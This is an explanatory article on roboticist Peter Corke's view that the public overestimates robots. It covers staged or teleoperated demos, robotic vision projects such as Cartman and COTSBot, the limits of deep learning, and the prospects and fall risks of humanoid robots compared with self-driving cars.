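# Peter Corke on hype and real capability in robots

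## Who is Peter Corke, and why does he say the public overestimates robots?

Peter Corke (born 1959) is an Australian roboticist and a distinguished professor emeritus at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. He works on robotic vision, in which a robot uses camera images to decide how to move and act. Engineering students mostly know him through his textbook, *Robotics, Vision and Control*, and the open-source software he wrote for teaching. Since at least 2011 he has argued, in the textbook and in interviews, that the public thinks robots are more capable than they are, largely because of fiction.

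Corke studied electrical engineering at the University of Melbourne and in 1984 joined CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, where he stayed for 25 years. According to his QUT profile, his work there included automated draglines (enormous excavators used in open-pit mines), driverless ore trucks for underground mines, weed-spraying vehicles, and underwater robots for environmental monitoring. He founded CSIRO's Autonomous Systems Laboratory and moved to QUT in 2010. He directed the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision from 2014 to 2020 and left full-time university work in January 2024.

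Corke began teaching as a sideline. In an interview with the trade magazine Control Design, *2025 robotics honoree shares insights on education, AI and the future*, he said that he spent countless Sundays on the software and wrote the first edition of the book in a year off between jobs. His first open online courses had more students than the university's whole first-year intake, and his Robot Academy still offers free video lessons. In May 2025 he received the Joseph F. Engelberger Award for education, which an industry association gives in memory of the entrepreneur who founded industrial robotics. QUT (2025) reported that the judges credited him with shaping how people build, integrate and teach robots.

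### His ties to robot companies

Corke also works with businesses, which matters when weighing what he says about the industry. He advises Emesent, a drone-mapping company, and ARMHub, an Australian centre for robotics in manufacturing. At LYRO Robotics, which makes packing robots, he is a technical advisor according to QUT and chief roboticist according to Control Design. *Robots*, QUT's announcement of a public talk from his years at the vision centre, introduces him as chief scientist of Dorabot, another robotics company. He has consulted for MathWorks, which sells MATLAB, and wrote the MATLAB edition of his textbook, *Robotics, Vision and Control*, with two MathWorks employees (Corke, Jachimczyk and Pillat, 2023).

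These ties could bias him in more than one direction. People with a stake in robot firms usually gain when the public believes in robots, so his complaint that the public believes too much runs against his obvious interest. His doubts about humanoid robots in factories may serve that interest, because a company that sells packing robots could lose business to a general-purpose humanoid. An adviser to that company therefore has a reason, conscious or not, to find the humanoid unconvincing. Nothing suggests that LYRO shaped his opinion, and readers can judge his reasons on their merits. But they should know about the connection, which his work does not always mention. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a journal article he co-signed, carries a declaration of no competing interests, though journals differ on what they ask authors to declare.

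### What he means by a robot

Engelberger used to say that he could not define a robot but knew one when he saw it. Corke quotes the line in the third edition of his textbook, but finds it more useful to define a robot as a goal-oriented machine that can sense, plan and act.

When a robot arm picks up a mug, software uses a camera image to estimate where the mug is and which way its handle points. A planning program then works out a path for the hand that avoids obstacles such as a kettle. Motors move the joints along that path while sensors measure the angle of each joint. The camera then takes another picture and the cycle repeats, so the next plan can allow for the mug having slid a little. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action feeds into the next decision. Early industrial robots used much less feedback. The arm that George Devol patented in 1961 stored a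 sequence of movements on a rotating drum, and factories made such machines useful by bringing every part to the same place in the same order.

Picking up the mug is an example of manipulation, which means grasping, moving and using objects with a robot arm or hand. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs. Embodied AI is the broader term for AI that senses and acts in the physical world through any kind of body, such as an arm, a vehicle or a humanoid.

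Some machines look like robots but fall short of the definition because a person controls them from a distance, which is called teleoperation. Corke's textbook calls these machines telerobots and traces them back to a radio-controlled boat that Nikola Tesla demonstrated in 1898. They include surgical robots and the submersibles that explored the wreck of the *Titanic*. Their motors and joints may be superb, but a person does the planning. In many other cases, the person and the machine share control. Operators on Earth tell a Mars rover where to go, and the rover finds its own way there. In some cars, the computer keeps the lane while the driver controls the speed.

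### Two ideas from fiction

Corke complained about fiction's influence well before the current wave of humanoids. In *Introduction* (2011), the opening chapter of the textbook's first edition, he wrote that science fiction had strongly influenced what many people expect of a robot, and that sadly "the practice of robotics is far behind this popular conception". The third edition repeats the complaint, although robots had advanced by then. His 2011 example of the coming wave of robots was the robot vacuum cleaner, and the third edition adds driverless cars on public roads.

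Corke gives his fullest explanation in the 2025 interview with Control Design. Asked where the public's and the industry's views of robots overlap and where they differ, he said that books and films put two ideas into people's minds. The first is that robots are much more skilled and humanlike than any real robot is. His examples were R2-D2 repairing a spacecraft in *Star Wars* and the robot that looks after an old man in *Robot & Frank*. He pointed out that these robots are people in metal suits, so "no wonder they seem intelligent and capable".

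This argument is stronger than it may look, because balance, eyesight, a sure grip and the ability to follow a conversation are expensive to build into a robot, while a film gets all of them by hiring an actor. The audience then attributes the actor's abilities to the robot. *Hard truths about robots and AI*, from the Singapore government science and technology agency HTX, illustrates the effect. It opens with its writer, a science fiction buff, admitting disappointment that today's robots neither move as fluidly nor converse as intelligently as the ones in films. The writer compares them with the police droids in the 2015 film *Chappie*.

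The second idea is that robots will destroy us. Corke named the *Terminator* films as its most famous form and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots* as its first. Čapek's robots are artificial people who do the work of humans until they revolt, and the word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour. Corke then traced the idea further back, more hesitantly, to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and "maybe" to the Jewish legend of the Golem. He was right to hesitate, because Frankenstein's creature is one being with a grievance against one man, which is quite different from an uprising of machines. The stories mostly share the fear that a made thing will turn on its maker.

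Corke offered this as an observation from a long career and cited no survey. The psychologists Dario Krpan and Frédéric Basso surveyed 9,274 people in Britain and the United States across seven studies for LSE's *What we feel about robots* (2024). They asked participants where robots are at work, sorted the answers into 28 domains from education to hospitality, and then collected the thoughts, feelings and behaviours that each domain brought to mind. The responses varied enormously, so "two ideas" is too simple a description of public opinion. However, the survey cannot show whether people overestimate robots, because it recorded how they react to them.

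Corke's complaint that the public overestimates robots is about those with faces and legs. He made an exception for industrial robots, saying the public's picture of them is "quite ill-formed", perhaps a memory of a documentary with long lines of orange arms building cars. Industrial buyers care about cost, payload, speed, support and how easily the robot fits into a plant.

### Online video and the Optimus event

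In the same answer, Corke said that YouTube now reinforces the first idea. He said it has many videos of increasingly capable humanoid and four-legged robots, but in some of them a person is steering the robot or the editor has sped up the footage. He did not claim this of every video, and he named no company.

Staged robot demonstrations date back to at least 1966, when Engelberger took a Unimate, the first industrial robot, onto Johnny Carson's television show. According to Corke's textbook, the robot poured beer and conducted the band.

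The best-known recent case is Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus, which danced, served guests and chatted with them at a company event on October 10, 2024. Emma Cosgrove of Business Insider reported on October 21 that several news outlets had suggested it might have been remotely controlled. According to a summary of the coverage on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), a Japanese website that logs such episodes, reporters established that human operators were behind many of the actions, and investors and analysts called the show dishonest and misleading. Tesla's side and an executive at the chip maker Nvidia defended it, arguing that remote control of a humanoid also takes advanced technology and is a step towards autonomy.

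The defence has some merit. A machine that can pour a drink under remote control has working hands, motors and balance, and engineers use human demonstrations to train robots. But in terms of Corke's definition, Tesla had shown a robot that could act, and many in the audience made the mistake he warned about by thinking it could also sense and plan. The event supports only his point about remote control, because live action can't be sped up.

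Later events give some idea of how much the operators were contributing. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) says that Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in September 2026, and cites a report that the hands broke and the AI could not carry its skills over to new situations. A month later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had pushed his target for customer deliveries to late 2027, citing the hands, durability and the AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). He also said that Tesla lacked training data and needed 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots practising in an "Optimus Academy", according to *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026).

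### What to check in a robot video

Anyone watching a robot video can take two questions from Corke's remark, one about speed and one about control. Two other questions, which he did not raise in the interview, matter at least as much.

- At what speed does the video play? At ten times normal speed, a robot that takes five minutes to fold a shirt appears to need thirty seconds, and its pauses vanish. Some makers print the speed in a corner of the picture. If they do not, people or running water in the background will often give it away.
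- Who is controlling the robot? "Autonomous" should mean that nobody was steering, and even then a person may have chosen the goal or stood by to take over. A video that is silent on the point leaves the question open.
- How many takes did it need? Suppose a robot succeeds at a task one time in five. If the crew films ten attempts, the chance of at least one clean success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The published clip would look the same as one from a robot that never fails.
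- Is the setting new to the robot? A kitchen in which the robot has practised for weeks is closer to a factory cell than to a stranger's home. Billard and colleagues list the transfer of skills from one environment to another among the long-term problems of the field, and note that methods built for structured industrial settings struggle with the variety of objects in an ordinary house.

In a Unitree video from October 2026, the Chinese manufacturer's new H2-X humanoid fights off an intruder, lifts a car off a trapped victim and pulls a pedestrian out of traffic. The video never shows whether an operator was controlling the robot, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news. Unitree had published no specifications for the model, and the caption specified that the advertised eight hours of endurance were standing time. Viewers therefore have no way to tell whether the robot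 can do what it appears to do.

### Where his views are on record

Corke has addressed hype directly in a few sentences in successive editions of a textbook and in one long answer in a trade magazine. He has written no book or long essay about it, so anything more must be inferred from his remarks on related topics. Most of those remarks come from interviews about his career, including Robohub's *Robotics then and now* (2014), Pells's *Interview with Peter Corke* for Times Higher Education (early 2018), Robohub's *Robots in Depth with Peter Corke* (early 2018) and Robohub's *Real Roboticist focus series #4* (2021). He also appeared with his two MathWorks co-authors on a podcast, *The Fundamentals of Robotics* (2024), whose episode page links to a list of MathWorks products.

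The 2025 roadmap's central caution, that sensing and acting in the physical world are harder than analysing data in isolation, matches what Corke says elsewhere. He was willing to put his name to it, but eleven people signed it and Aude Billard, of the Swiss university EPFL, led the writing, so the text doesn't show which sentences are his.

Two of Corke's recent media appearances add less than their titles suggest. The Australian Cobotics Centre (2025) records that he appeared on ABC Radio National's Breakfast programme on November 25, 2025, in a segment about advancing robotics in Australia, but it quotes nothing from the segment. The notes for a 2026 episode of the podcast Untangling Web3 define a robot by perception, planning and actuation, which is very close to the definition in his textbook. They also describe humanoids as "rapidly moving from science fiction into reality", but this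 is the show's publicity and should not be read as a change in Corke's views.

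## Why are seeing and handling things hard for a robot?

Unlike parts in a factory, fruit on a farm doesn't turn up in the same place every time, so a picking robot has to find each piece before it can pick it. In Balinski's *The vision thing*, an interview for the Australian trade magazine PACE, Corke argued for using cameras to do this. The article is undated, but it mentions an upcoming contest in Leipzig, which places it in 2016.

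### Lidar and cameras

Many of the best-known robots of the time, including Google's self-driving car, relied on lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing how long a pulse of laser light takes to bounce back. Light takes about 67 billionths of a second to reach a wall 10 metres away and return. The sensor sweeps the beam around to build up a point cloud, a set of measured 3D points.

Corke called a point cloud an "impoverished view" of the world. Balinski explains that the points carry no colour or texture and don't show what anything is. A ripe capsicum (sweet pepper) and an unripe one of the same size would produce much the same points. A photograph captures colour and texture over a large area at once, and cameras are light, use little power and cost about a dollar each in bulk.

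A photograph doesn't record how far away things are. A robot can work out distances from two cameras side by side, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. The distance is Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. With cameras 10 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 1 metre away shifts by 100 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by about a centimetre. At 10 metres the object shifts by only 10 pixels, and the same error changes the estimate by about a metre. A lidar's error hardly grows over that range, so the designers of driverless cars had good reason to choose it. Corke's argument is strongest for work at arm's length, where stereo cameras are accurate and the robot must know what it is about to touch.

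Neural networks have since made cameras more useful at that range. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon warehouse robot that uses stereo cameras and a network trained to estimate depth even through the elastic bands across the front of each shelf.

### Weeds, capsicums and starfish

One of Corke's examples was AgBot II, a QUT prototype that drove slowly over a field, classified the plants beneath it and sprayed or dug out the weeds. He told Balinski that it "knows a lot of weeds now". His colleague Tristan Perez said in Research Career's *Field day for farm-bots* that the team had so far concentrated on three species. The system picked the correct species in 99 percent of the images. Corke's Australian Centre for Robotic Vision reported a success rate above 90 percent in field trials, where the system also had to spot the weeds. The project ended in 2017 without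 a commercial product.

The AgBot team said the robot could cut pesticide use by 60 percent. *Precision robotic spot-spraying* reports that a different machine, in trials on 25 hectares of sugarcane, cut use by 35 percent on average and by up to 65 percent where weeds were sparse. So the AgBot figure is plausible for a field with fairly few weeds but probably too high for an average one.

A robot that picks capsicums also has to touch the plant. In *Autonomous Sweet Pepper Harvesting for Protected Cropping Systems*, Lehnert, English and colleagues (2017) tested a robot called Harvey that Corke's centre had supported. Harvey moves a depth camera past the plants to build a 3D model, finds the red fruit, attaches a suction cup and cuts the stalk with a vibrating blade. In its first trial on a Queensland farm, it harvested 14 of 24 capsicums. It cut 22 free, but the suction cup often failed to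 attach because leaves or string were in the way or the fruit had an odd shape.

The team improved the way Harvey chose its grip, and in the second trial the cup attached to 21 of 26 capsicums. But these were a different variety, with short, thick stalks that did not always point straight up. The blade often missed the stalks, and the harvest fell to 11 of 26. The researchers contributed to these results by removing leaves or moving the fruit after repeated failures.

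Newer machines do better, although the comparison is loose because the crops differ. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) reports success in 80 percent of 1,738 attempts in Washington State orchards. A blueberry robot, *CLASP* (2026), harvested 23 of the 25 clusters it tried, with a person driving it between bushes.

Corke's third example was COTSBot, an underwater robot that finds crown-of-thorns starfish and injects them with bile salts. The starfish eat the coral of the Great Barrier Reef. COTSBot's designer, Matthew Dunbabin, first tried to detect them by their spiky texture, but his accuracy stalled at about 65 percent because some corals are spiky too, according to ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*. He and Feras Dayoub then used shape, structure and colour instead. IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot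 Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* (2015) reported that this work, which Corke co-authored, raised detection to well over 99 percent.

Better chemistry also made the robot practical. Divers used to inject each starfish more than ten times, but from 2014 a single dose was enough, according to QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species*. In early trials, people used the robot's cameras to approve every injection. They then watched while it worked by itself, according to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*.

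The plan in 2015 was for small fleets of robots to kill most of the starfish and leave the rest to divers, but divers still do the job. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority records that in 2025–26 divers spent 17,528 hours underwater and killed 64,879 starfish, or fewer than four an hour. According to Xinhua's *Scientists attract wild starfish using natural lure on Great Barrier Reef* (2026), the starfish are hard to find in complex reef habitats, and researchers are testing a chemical lure.

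QUT gives a detection accuracy of 99.4 percent for its reef robots, but a robot that accurate can still raise many false alarms when starfish are rare. Suppose it checks 10,000 patches of reef, ten of which contain a starfish, and is wrong about 0.6 percent of the patches with starfish and 0.6 percent of those without. It will find about ten starfish and raise about 60 false alarms. A robot can reject many of the false alarms by looking again from another angle before it injects.

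### The Amazon contest

The contest in Leipzig was the Amazon Picking Challenge. Amazon's robots could already carry shelves to a worker, but the worker still had to pick out the item. The company offered a prize for machines that could do the picking. Corke said the task had some similarities to picking capsicums. The robot has to recognise an item by its colour, shape and texture, and if the item is at the back of a shelf, remove it without pulling anything else onto the floor.

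Corke's centre came sixth in picking that year and fourteenth in the reverse task, stowing. In 2017 it won with a robot called Cartman. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017), which lists Corke among its 22 authors, explains the design. The team had previously used a jointed arm, which has to turn several joints at once to move its hand in a straight line and can easily knock its elbow on a shelf. Cartman's hand instead hangs from a frame and slides along three straight axes, like the claw in an arcade machine. It has a suction cup for most items and a two-plate gripper for things that suction cannot hold, such as gloves and marbles.

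Half the items in each run were new, and teams received them only 45 minutes beforehand. Cartman's team photographed each new item in seven positions and spent about half an hour retraining a neural network to label every pixel of an image with the item it belonged to. The software used depth measurements to choose where to grip. These were often missing for black or shiny items, so the software aimed for the middle of the item in the colour image and lowered the hand until a sensor registered contact. The robot then used scales under the containers to check that it had picked up something of the right weight.

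In the final, Cartman stowed 14 of 16 items and picked all nine of the ordered items available to it, scoring 272 points to the runner-up's 235. Only 63 percent of its grasps succeeded. Two teams with higher success rates, 79 and 78 percent, scored only 170 and 30 points. Morrison and colleagues credit the win to how their robot detected and corrected errors. If suction failed at one point, Cartman tried the next best point without taking another picture, and it moved other things aside to uncover the last item on its list. It was still slow, making about 120 picks an hour, compared with roughly 400 for a person.

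By 2025, an Amazon robot was doing the contest's stowing task in a working warehouse. Hudson and colleagues report more than 500,000 stows, at human speed and packing density, in a building with over a million different products, while the contest had used only tens of items. But a person still takes each item out of the jumbled container and puts it on a conveyor, partly to check for damage, so the robot avoids picking from clutter, which Cartman had to do.

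Picking from shelves is less reliable. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), Amazon's Vulcan robot succeeded in 91 percent of 5,157 attempts to remove an item in early 2025, but about 19 percent of requests went to people because the software could not find a workable plan. By October 2026 Amazon had over a million robots, but only a few thousand were arms that could grasp things. Amazon also stopped using Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, within about four months of announcing it, as an update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (2025) confirms.

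### The limits of deep learning in 2018

Cartman's image-labelling network uses deep learning, in which a many-layered neural network learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In 2016 a group of roboticists held a workshop called "Are the Skeptics Right?" and found hardly any sceptics left. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) then set out the problems that remained. Corke is the last of its eleven authors, so the paper represents a shared view.

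They distinguished computer vision, which turns images into information, from robotic vision, which turns images into actions. If a photo app mislabels a pedestrian, a picture gets misfiled, but the same mistake in a driverless car can kill someone. This difference remains, and it makes every other weakness of a vision system more serious.

The neural networks of 2018 were weak at recognizing objects that never appeared in their training. A network trained only on cups and bowls may label a hat as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. Amazon's stowing robot now constantly handles new products, although people screen out unsuitable ones first. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, are also trained on much broader data than the 2018 networks.

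Sünderhauf and colleagues also wanted networks to estimate their uncertainty accurately. About 90 percent of the answers that a network scores at 0.9 should be right, but in 2018 the scores did not match accuracy in this way. Amazon's engineers have since used real stowing attempts to train their software to predict the chance that an item will fit into a given space. The software uses these predictions to choose which item to stow where. This is good progress on one narrow task, for which Amazon has an enormous number of examples.

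A robot can reduce its uncertainty by moving its camera or pushing things out of the way. Cartman used hand-written rules to do both, and the 2018 paper called for systems that learn to do this themselves. Hidden objects are still a problem. *CLASP* found that seeing and approaching the blueberries limited the robot more than the gripper did.

The last problem was the amount of practice a robot needs. A simulated arm needed about 50 million steps to learn to reach for a target, which took 24 hours on a cluster of computers. The same training on the real arm would have taken 53 days without a break. Simulation saves time, but a simulated world never quite matches the real one, so a skill learned there may not work on a real robot.

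A skill learned in simulation can work quite well on a real robot. In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting* (2026), a controller trained in simulation reached 136 of 144 lettuces in a real greenhouse. Most of the losses came afterwards, in cutting and holding the lettuces, and 108 ended up in the basket. The gap between simulation and reality was wider for the robot in *Vision-guided Autonomous Dual-arm Extraction Robot for Bell Pepper Harvesting* (2026), which succeeded 92 percent of the time in simulation but harvested only 30 of 47 real peppers, hung on artificial plants indoors.

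### Why a few hours is a long time

In January 2018, about six months after Cartman's win, Pells asked Corke what the biggest misconception about his field was. He said it was the idea that robots are going to take your job, when researchers were "happy if our robots do something useful for a few hours". He was talking about the robots of that time, and in the same interview he said that robotics might eventually replace all physical labour.

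Cartman's record fits the remark. In a 7.2-hour test, the robot attempted 863 grasps, and 72 percent succeeded. People had to step in eleven times, or about once every 40 minutes.

Long runs are difficult because small failure rates add up. If a robot succeeds at 99 percent of its actions, and each action is independent, it will fail five times on average over 500 actions, which would take about four hours at Cartman's pace. The chance that it never fails is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. Even a 50 percent chance of a perfect run would require it to succeed at about 99.86 percent of its actions.

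Now suppose the robot's grip is no better, but it can detect and correct 96 percent of its failures, as Cartman did in the test. Uncorrected failures drop from 1 percent of actions to 0.04 percent, and the chance of getting through all 500 actions without human help rises to about 82 percent.

Real failures tend to cluster. A single pair of scissors caused 40 percent of Cartman's failed grasps, and a second try at something a gripper can't hold will probably fail too. Some mistakes also can't be undone. Harvey could reattach a loose suction cup, but it could not repair a capsicum that its blade had cut into.

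## What does he expect of humanoid robots?

Cartman hung from a frame, so a bad grasp only delayed it. A humanoid also has to keep its balance, and Corke doubts that this is worth the trouble in every job. In 2025 he told Control Design that humanoids were "a fork in the road for robotics", and he considered factories, more varied workplaces and homes separately.

### Where a humanoid might be useful

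Corke saw no added value in using a humanoid for jobs that factory arms already do. A humanoid would be slower, weaker and less accurate, and he suspected that many of these jobs don't need two arms. It also uses power to stay upright, unlike an arm on a fixed pedestal.

Corke thought that factory arms cost more than they should and that humanoids could make them cheaper. Engineers are developing cheap motors with high torque (turning force) for humanoids, and these might be used in arms, or at least force arm makers to cut their prices. A run of 60,000 humanoids with 25 motorised joints each would need 1.5 million motors, enough for 250,000 six-jointed arms. But a motor that is good enough for a walking leg may not be precise enough for an arm that has to return to exactly the same spot all day.

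Corke was more open to humanoids in places where people move around and do many different tasks. He said humanoids "may" compete seriously there with conveyor belts and autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), wheeled machines that carry goods around a site and plan their own routes. He stressed the "may" because conveyors and AMRs were mature and widely used, while humanoids were "still a promise". A typical AMR can bring a trolley of parts to a workbench but can't unload it. A humanoid might do both, though more slowly, and then sweep the floor.

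He thought the human shape made the most sense in the home. People could automate every appliance and chore separately, or "drop in a humanoid that can use all the tools we already have", such as saucepans and spoons. It could even drive the car. Dishwashers and washing machines already do some of the most repetitive housework. The remaining chores are mostly carrying, wiping, folding and tidying, and few of them would justify a machine of their own.

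### If it falls on someone

Corke worried most about the safety of humanoids in the home, particularly in the care of elderly people, which he called the commonly cited use. He said that if a humanoid lost its balance while helping a frail person and fell on them, "the outcome won't be good".

He gave no figures, but a rough calculation, which is not his, gives an idea of the danger. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules (mass × gravity × height, or 60 × 9.8 × 0.8), as much as a 10 kg sack falling 4.8 metres. If the robot topples like a rigid pole 1.6 metres tall, its head hits the floor at about 25 km/h.

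The person underneath would not absorb all of this energy, because the floor and the robot's frame would take some, and a robot could fold its legs to soften the fall. A 60 kg nurse would release as much energy by falling, but a nurse's body is softer than metal, and nurses rarely fall on patients. The risk therefore depends a lot on how often the robot falls. A robot that fell once in 1,000 hours would look steady in a demonstration, but if it worked eight hours a day in a home, it would fall about every four months.

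### The comparison with self-driving cars

Corke saw parallels between humanoids and the early days of self-driving cars. Investors had rushed in, but progress took much longer than people expected. Many promised delivery dates had passed, and only a very small number of companies were "getting close". He wasn't sure anybody was making money, and the cars still relied heavily on remote human backup drivers. Level 4 autonomy, which means driving without a human driver within a defined area or set of conditions, wasn't "an everyday thing yet".

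Robotaxis now operate in some American cities. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported in November that Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, was giving more than half a million rides a week. With a fleet of 4,488 vehicles, that comes to about 16 rides per car per day. According to Waymo, its cars drove more than 270 million miles by June 2026 with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

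The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

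Waymo has done less well on freeways. It began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them after incidents in May 2026, and gradually resumed them from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

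Waymo also recalled its whole fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. For now, the company's only remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in the crash statistics, but they put road workers at risk.

Level 4 always comes with limits, so a driverless car that has to avoid freeways still qualifies. Corke's remark was fair in 2025 but is now out of date in the cities Waymo serves, though it still holds in most other places. His point about human backup has held up better, because remote staff still help when a car runs into trouble. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the service "is not autonomous driving" but a highly automated system with many people behind the scenes.

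The comparison suggests a long delay for humanoids rather than failure. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls his first freeway ride in a self-driving Waymo in 2012. Passengers in California waited another 13 years for such rides and have lost them twice since.

Humanoid makers are already repeating parts of this history. Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of Optimus. The start-up 1X offers a home humanoid called NEO for $20,000, but company employees will operate it remotely to make up for its limited autonomy, according to The Star's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times profile of Brooks.

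The comparison with robotaxis has limits. A robotaxi only has to drive, while a humanoid in a home would have to do hundreds of jobs. A robotaxi can also often pull over and stop when it can't handle a situation, but a humanoid that switched itself off while standing would fall. However, a humanoid can start work behind a fence, whereas robotaxis had to share the road with the public from the start.

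### Brooks's harsher view

Brooks used to run MIT's AI laboratory, co-created the Roomba vacuum cleaner and began building humanoids in 1992. He agrees with Corke that a human shape leads people to expect human abilities, but he is much more pessimistic about humanoids. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he calls the idea that they will be able to step into people's manual jobs within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Like Corke, he has a commercial interest. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors who expect humanoids to take over soon have asked him why he bothers.

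His main argument is that videos of people using their hands don't record what the hands feel. Tesla and Figure, another American humanoid company, planned to train their robots on such videos. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

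Neural networks have learned to handle speech, images and text from huge amounts of data, so many people expect them to learn dexterity the same way. Brooks replies that engineers prepared the data in each of those cases.

- Speech systems first split the sound into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of work on telephone networks.
- Image networks have a built-in structure, inspired by studies of the brains of cats and monkeys, that lets them recognise a cat wherever it appears in the picture.
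- Language models work on text that a program has already cut into common words and parts of words.

Engineers have no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

The match experiment only partly supports Brooks. Touch at the fingertips made the woman much faster and surer, but she could still light the match without it, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. His argument is also mainly against training on video alone. Companies can add touch sensors, although Brooks thinks nobody has yet built good enough ones.

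Washing a saucepan or wringing out a cloth relies heavily on touch, which Corke didn't mention when he discussed humanoids with Control Design. If Brooks is right, the home is one of the hardest places for humanoids to work, though Corke thinks it is where they make the most sense.

The two men agree about falls, and Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He explains that people have springy tendons that help them walk, while today's humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to recover when they stumble. The legs get rid of this extra energy by pushing against the ground if the robot recovers, but if it falls, they may still be moving fast when they hit someone. This energy adds to the 470 joules from the fall itself. Brooks also told a reader that a walking robot can fall on someone because it loses power, which makes an ordinary emergency stop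 dangerous.

Brooks warns that people who feel safe beside a half-size humanoid should not assume that a full-size one is equally safe. He says that doubling every dimension multiplies the mass by 2³, so the robot needs eight times as much energy. The mass does increase eightfold, but the energy of a fall also depends on the height, which doubles too, so a fall releases 2⁴, or 16, times as much energy. A half-size copy of the 60 kg robot would weigh 7.5 kg, drop 0.4 metres and release about 29 joules. Brooks's factor of eight would be right for a leg swinging at the same speed in both robots. Real robots are not exact scale copies, but his warning, if anything, understates the danger of falls.

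He also doubts that humanoids will become cheap the way computers did. Chip makers could keep reducing the currents in their circuits, but a robot lifting a 10 kg box has to support the same weight whatever its design. He thinks the price might fall to a quarter of today's. Even a smaller drop in motor prices could bring the cheaper factory arms he hopes for.

### The makers' reply

Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told the New York Times that a general-purpose robot can be valuable without human-level dexterity. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that today's humanoids will fail. It doesn't support much larger promises, such as Elon Musk's statements that Optimus could probably do five times as much work in a year as a person and would make an excellent surgeon.

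Sales of humanoid robots have grown quickly. Makers shipped roughly 13,000 in 2025, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). They shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and may ship 60,000 over the full year, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* puts the half-year total at over 22,000. In both counts, two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three quarters of the robots.

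Of the 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, more than 13,000, or over 70 percent, went to industrial and commercial uses. In the same period a year earlier, about 2,500 did, or about half of shipments. AgiBot's G2 works on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, while Unitree's best-selling G1 is strongest in research and education, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*.

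Humanoids are now a real product, so "still a promise" understates their progress. But shipment figures don't show how much work the robots do, and a robot classed as "commercial" might be greeting customers. Autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) remain far more common, particularly in Amazon's warehouses. Brooks predicted that it would take more than ten years for anyone to deploy humanoids profitably, even with minimal dexterity. Unitree already makes a profit, but that doesn't show that its customers earn back what they pay for the robots.

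1X says that new mechanisms make NEO "uniquely safe and compliant around people". A compliant robot gives way when it bumps into someone, but this can make it less precise. Brooks's earlier company sold the robots Baxter and Sawyer, which were safe enough to work beside people. Industry observers told the New York Times that the safety mechanisms limited the robots' precision and held back sales, while Brooks blamed a design that buyers weren't used to. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International said that humanoids are not inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, and that homes are "new territory".

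In factories, companies can keep people away from the robot. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility, pointed out that industry already accepts this. The separation protects people if the robot falls, but it removes the advantage Corke saw in a humanoid, which was that it could move around a site and take on varied work. In a fenced-off cell, the humanoid has to compete with fixed arms, and Corke expects it to lose at the jobs they already do.

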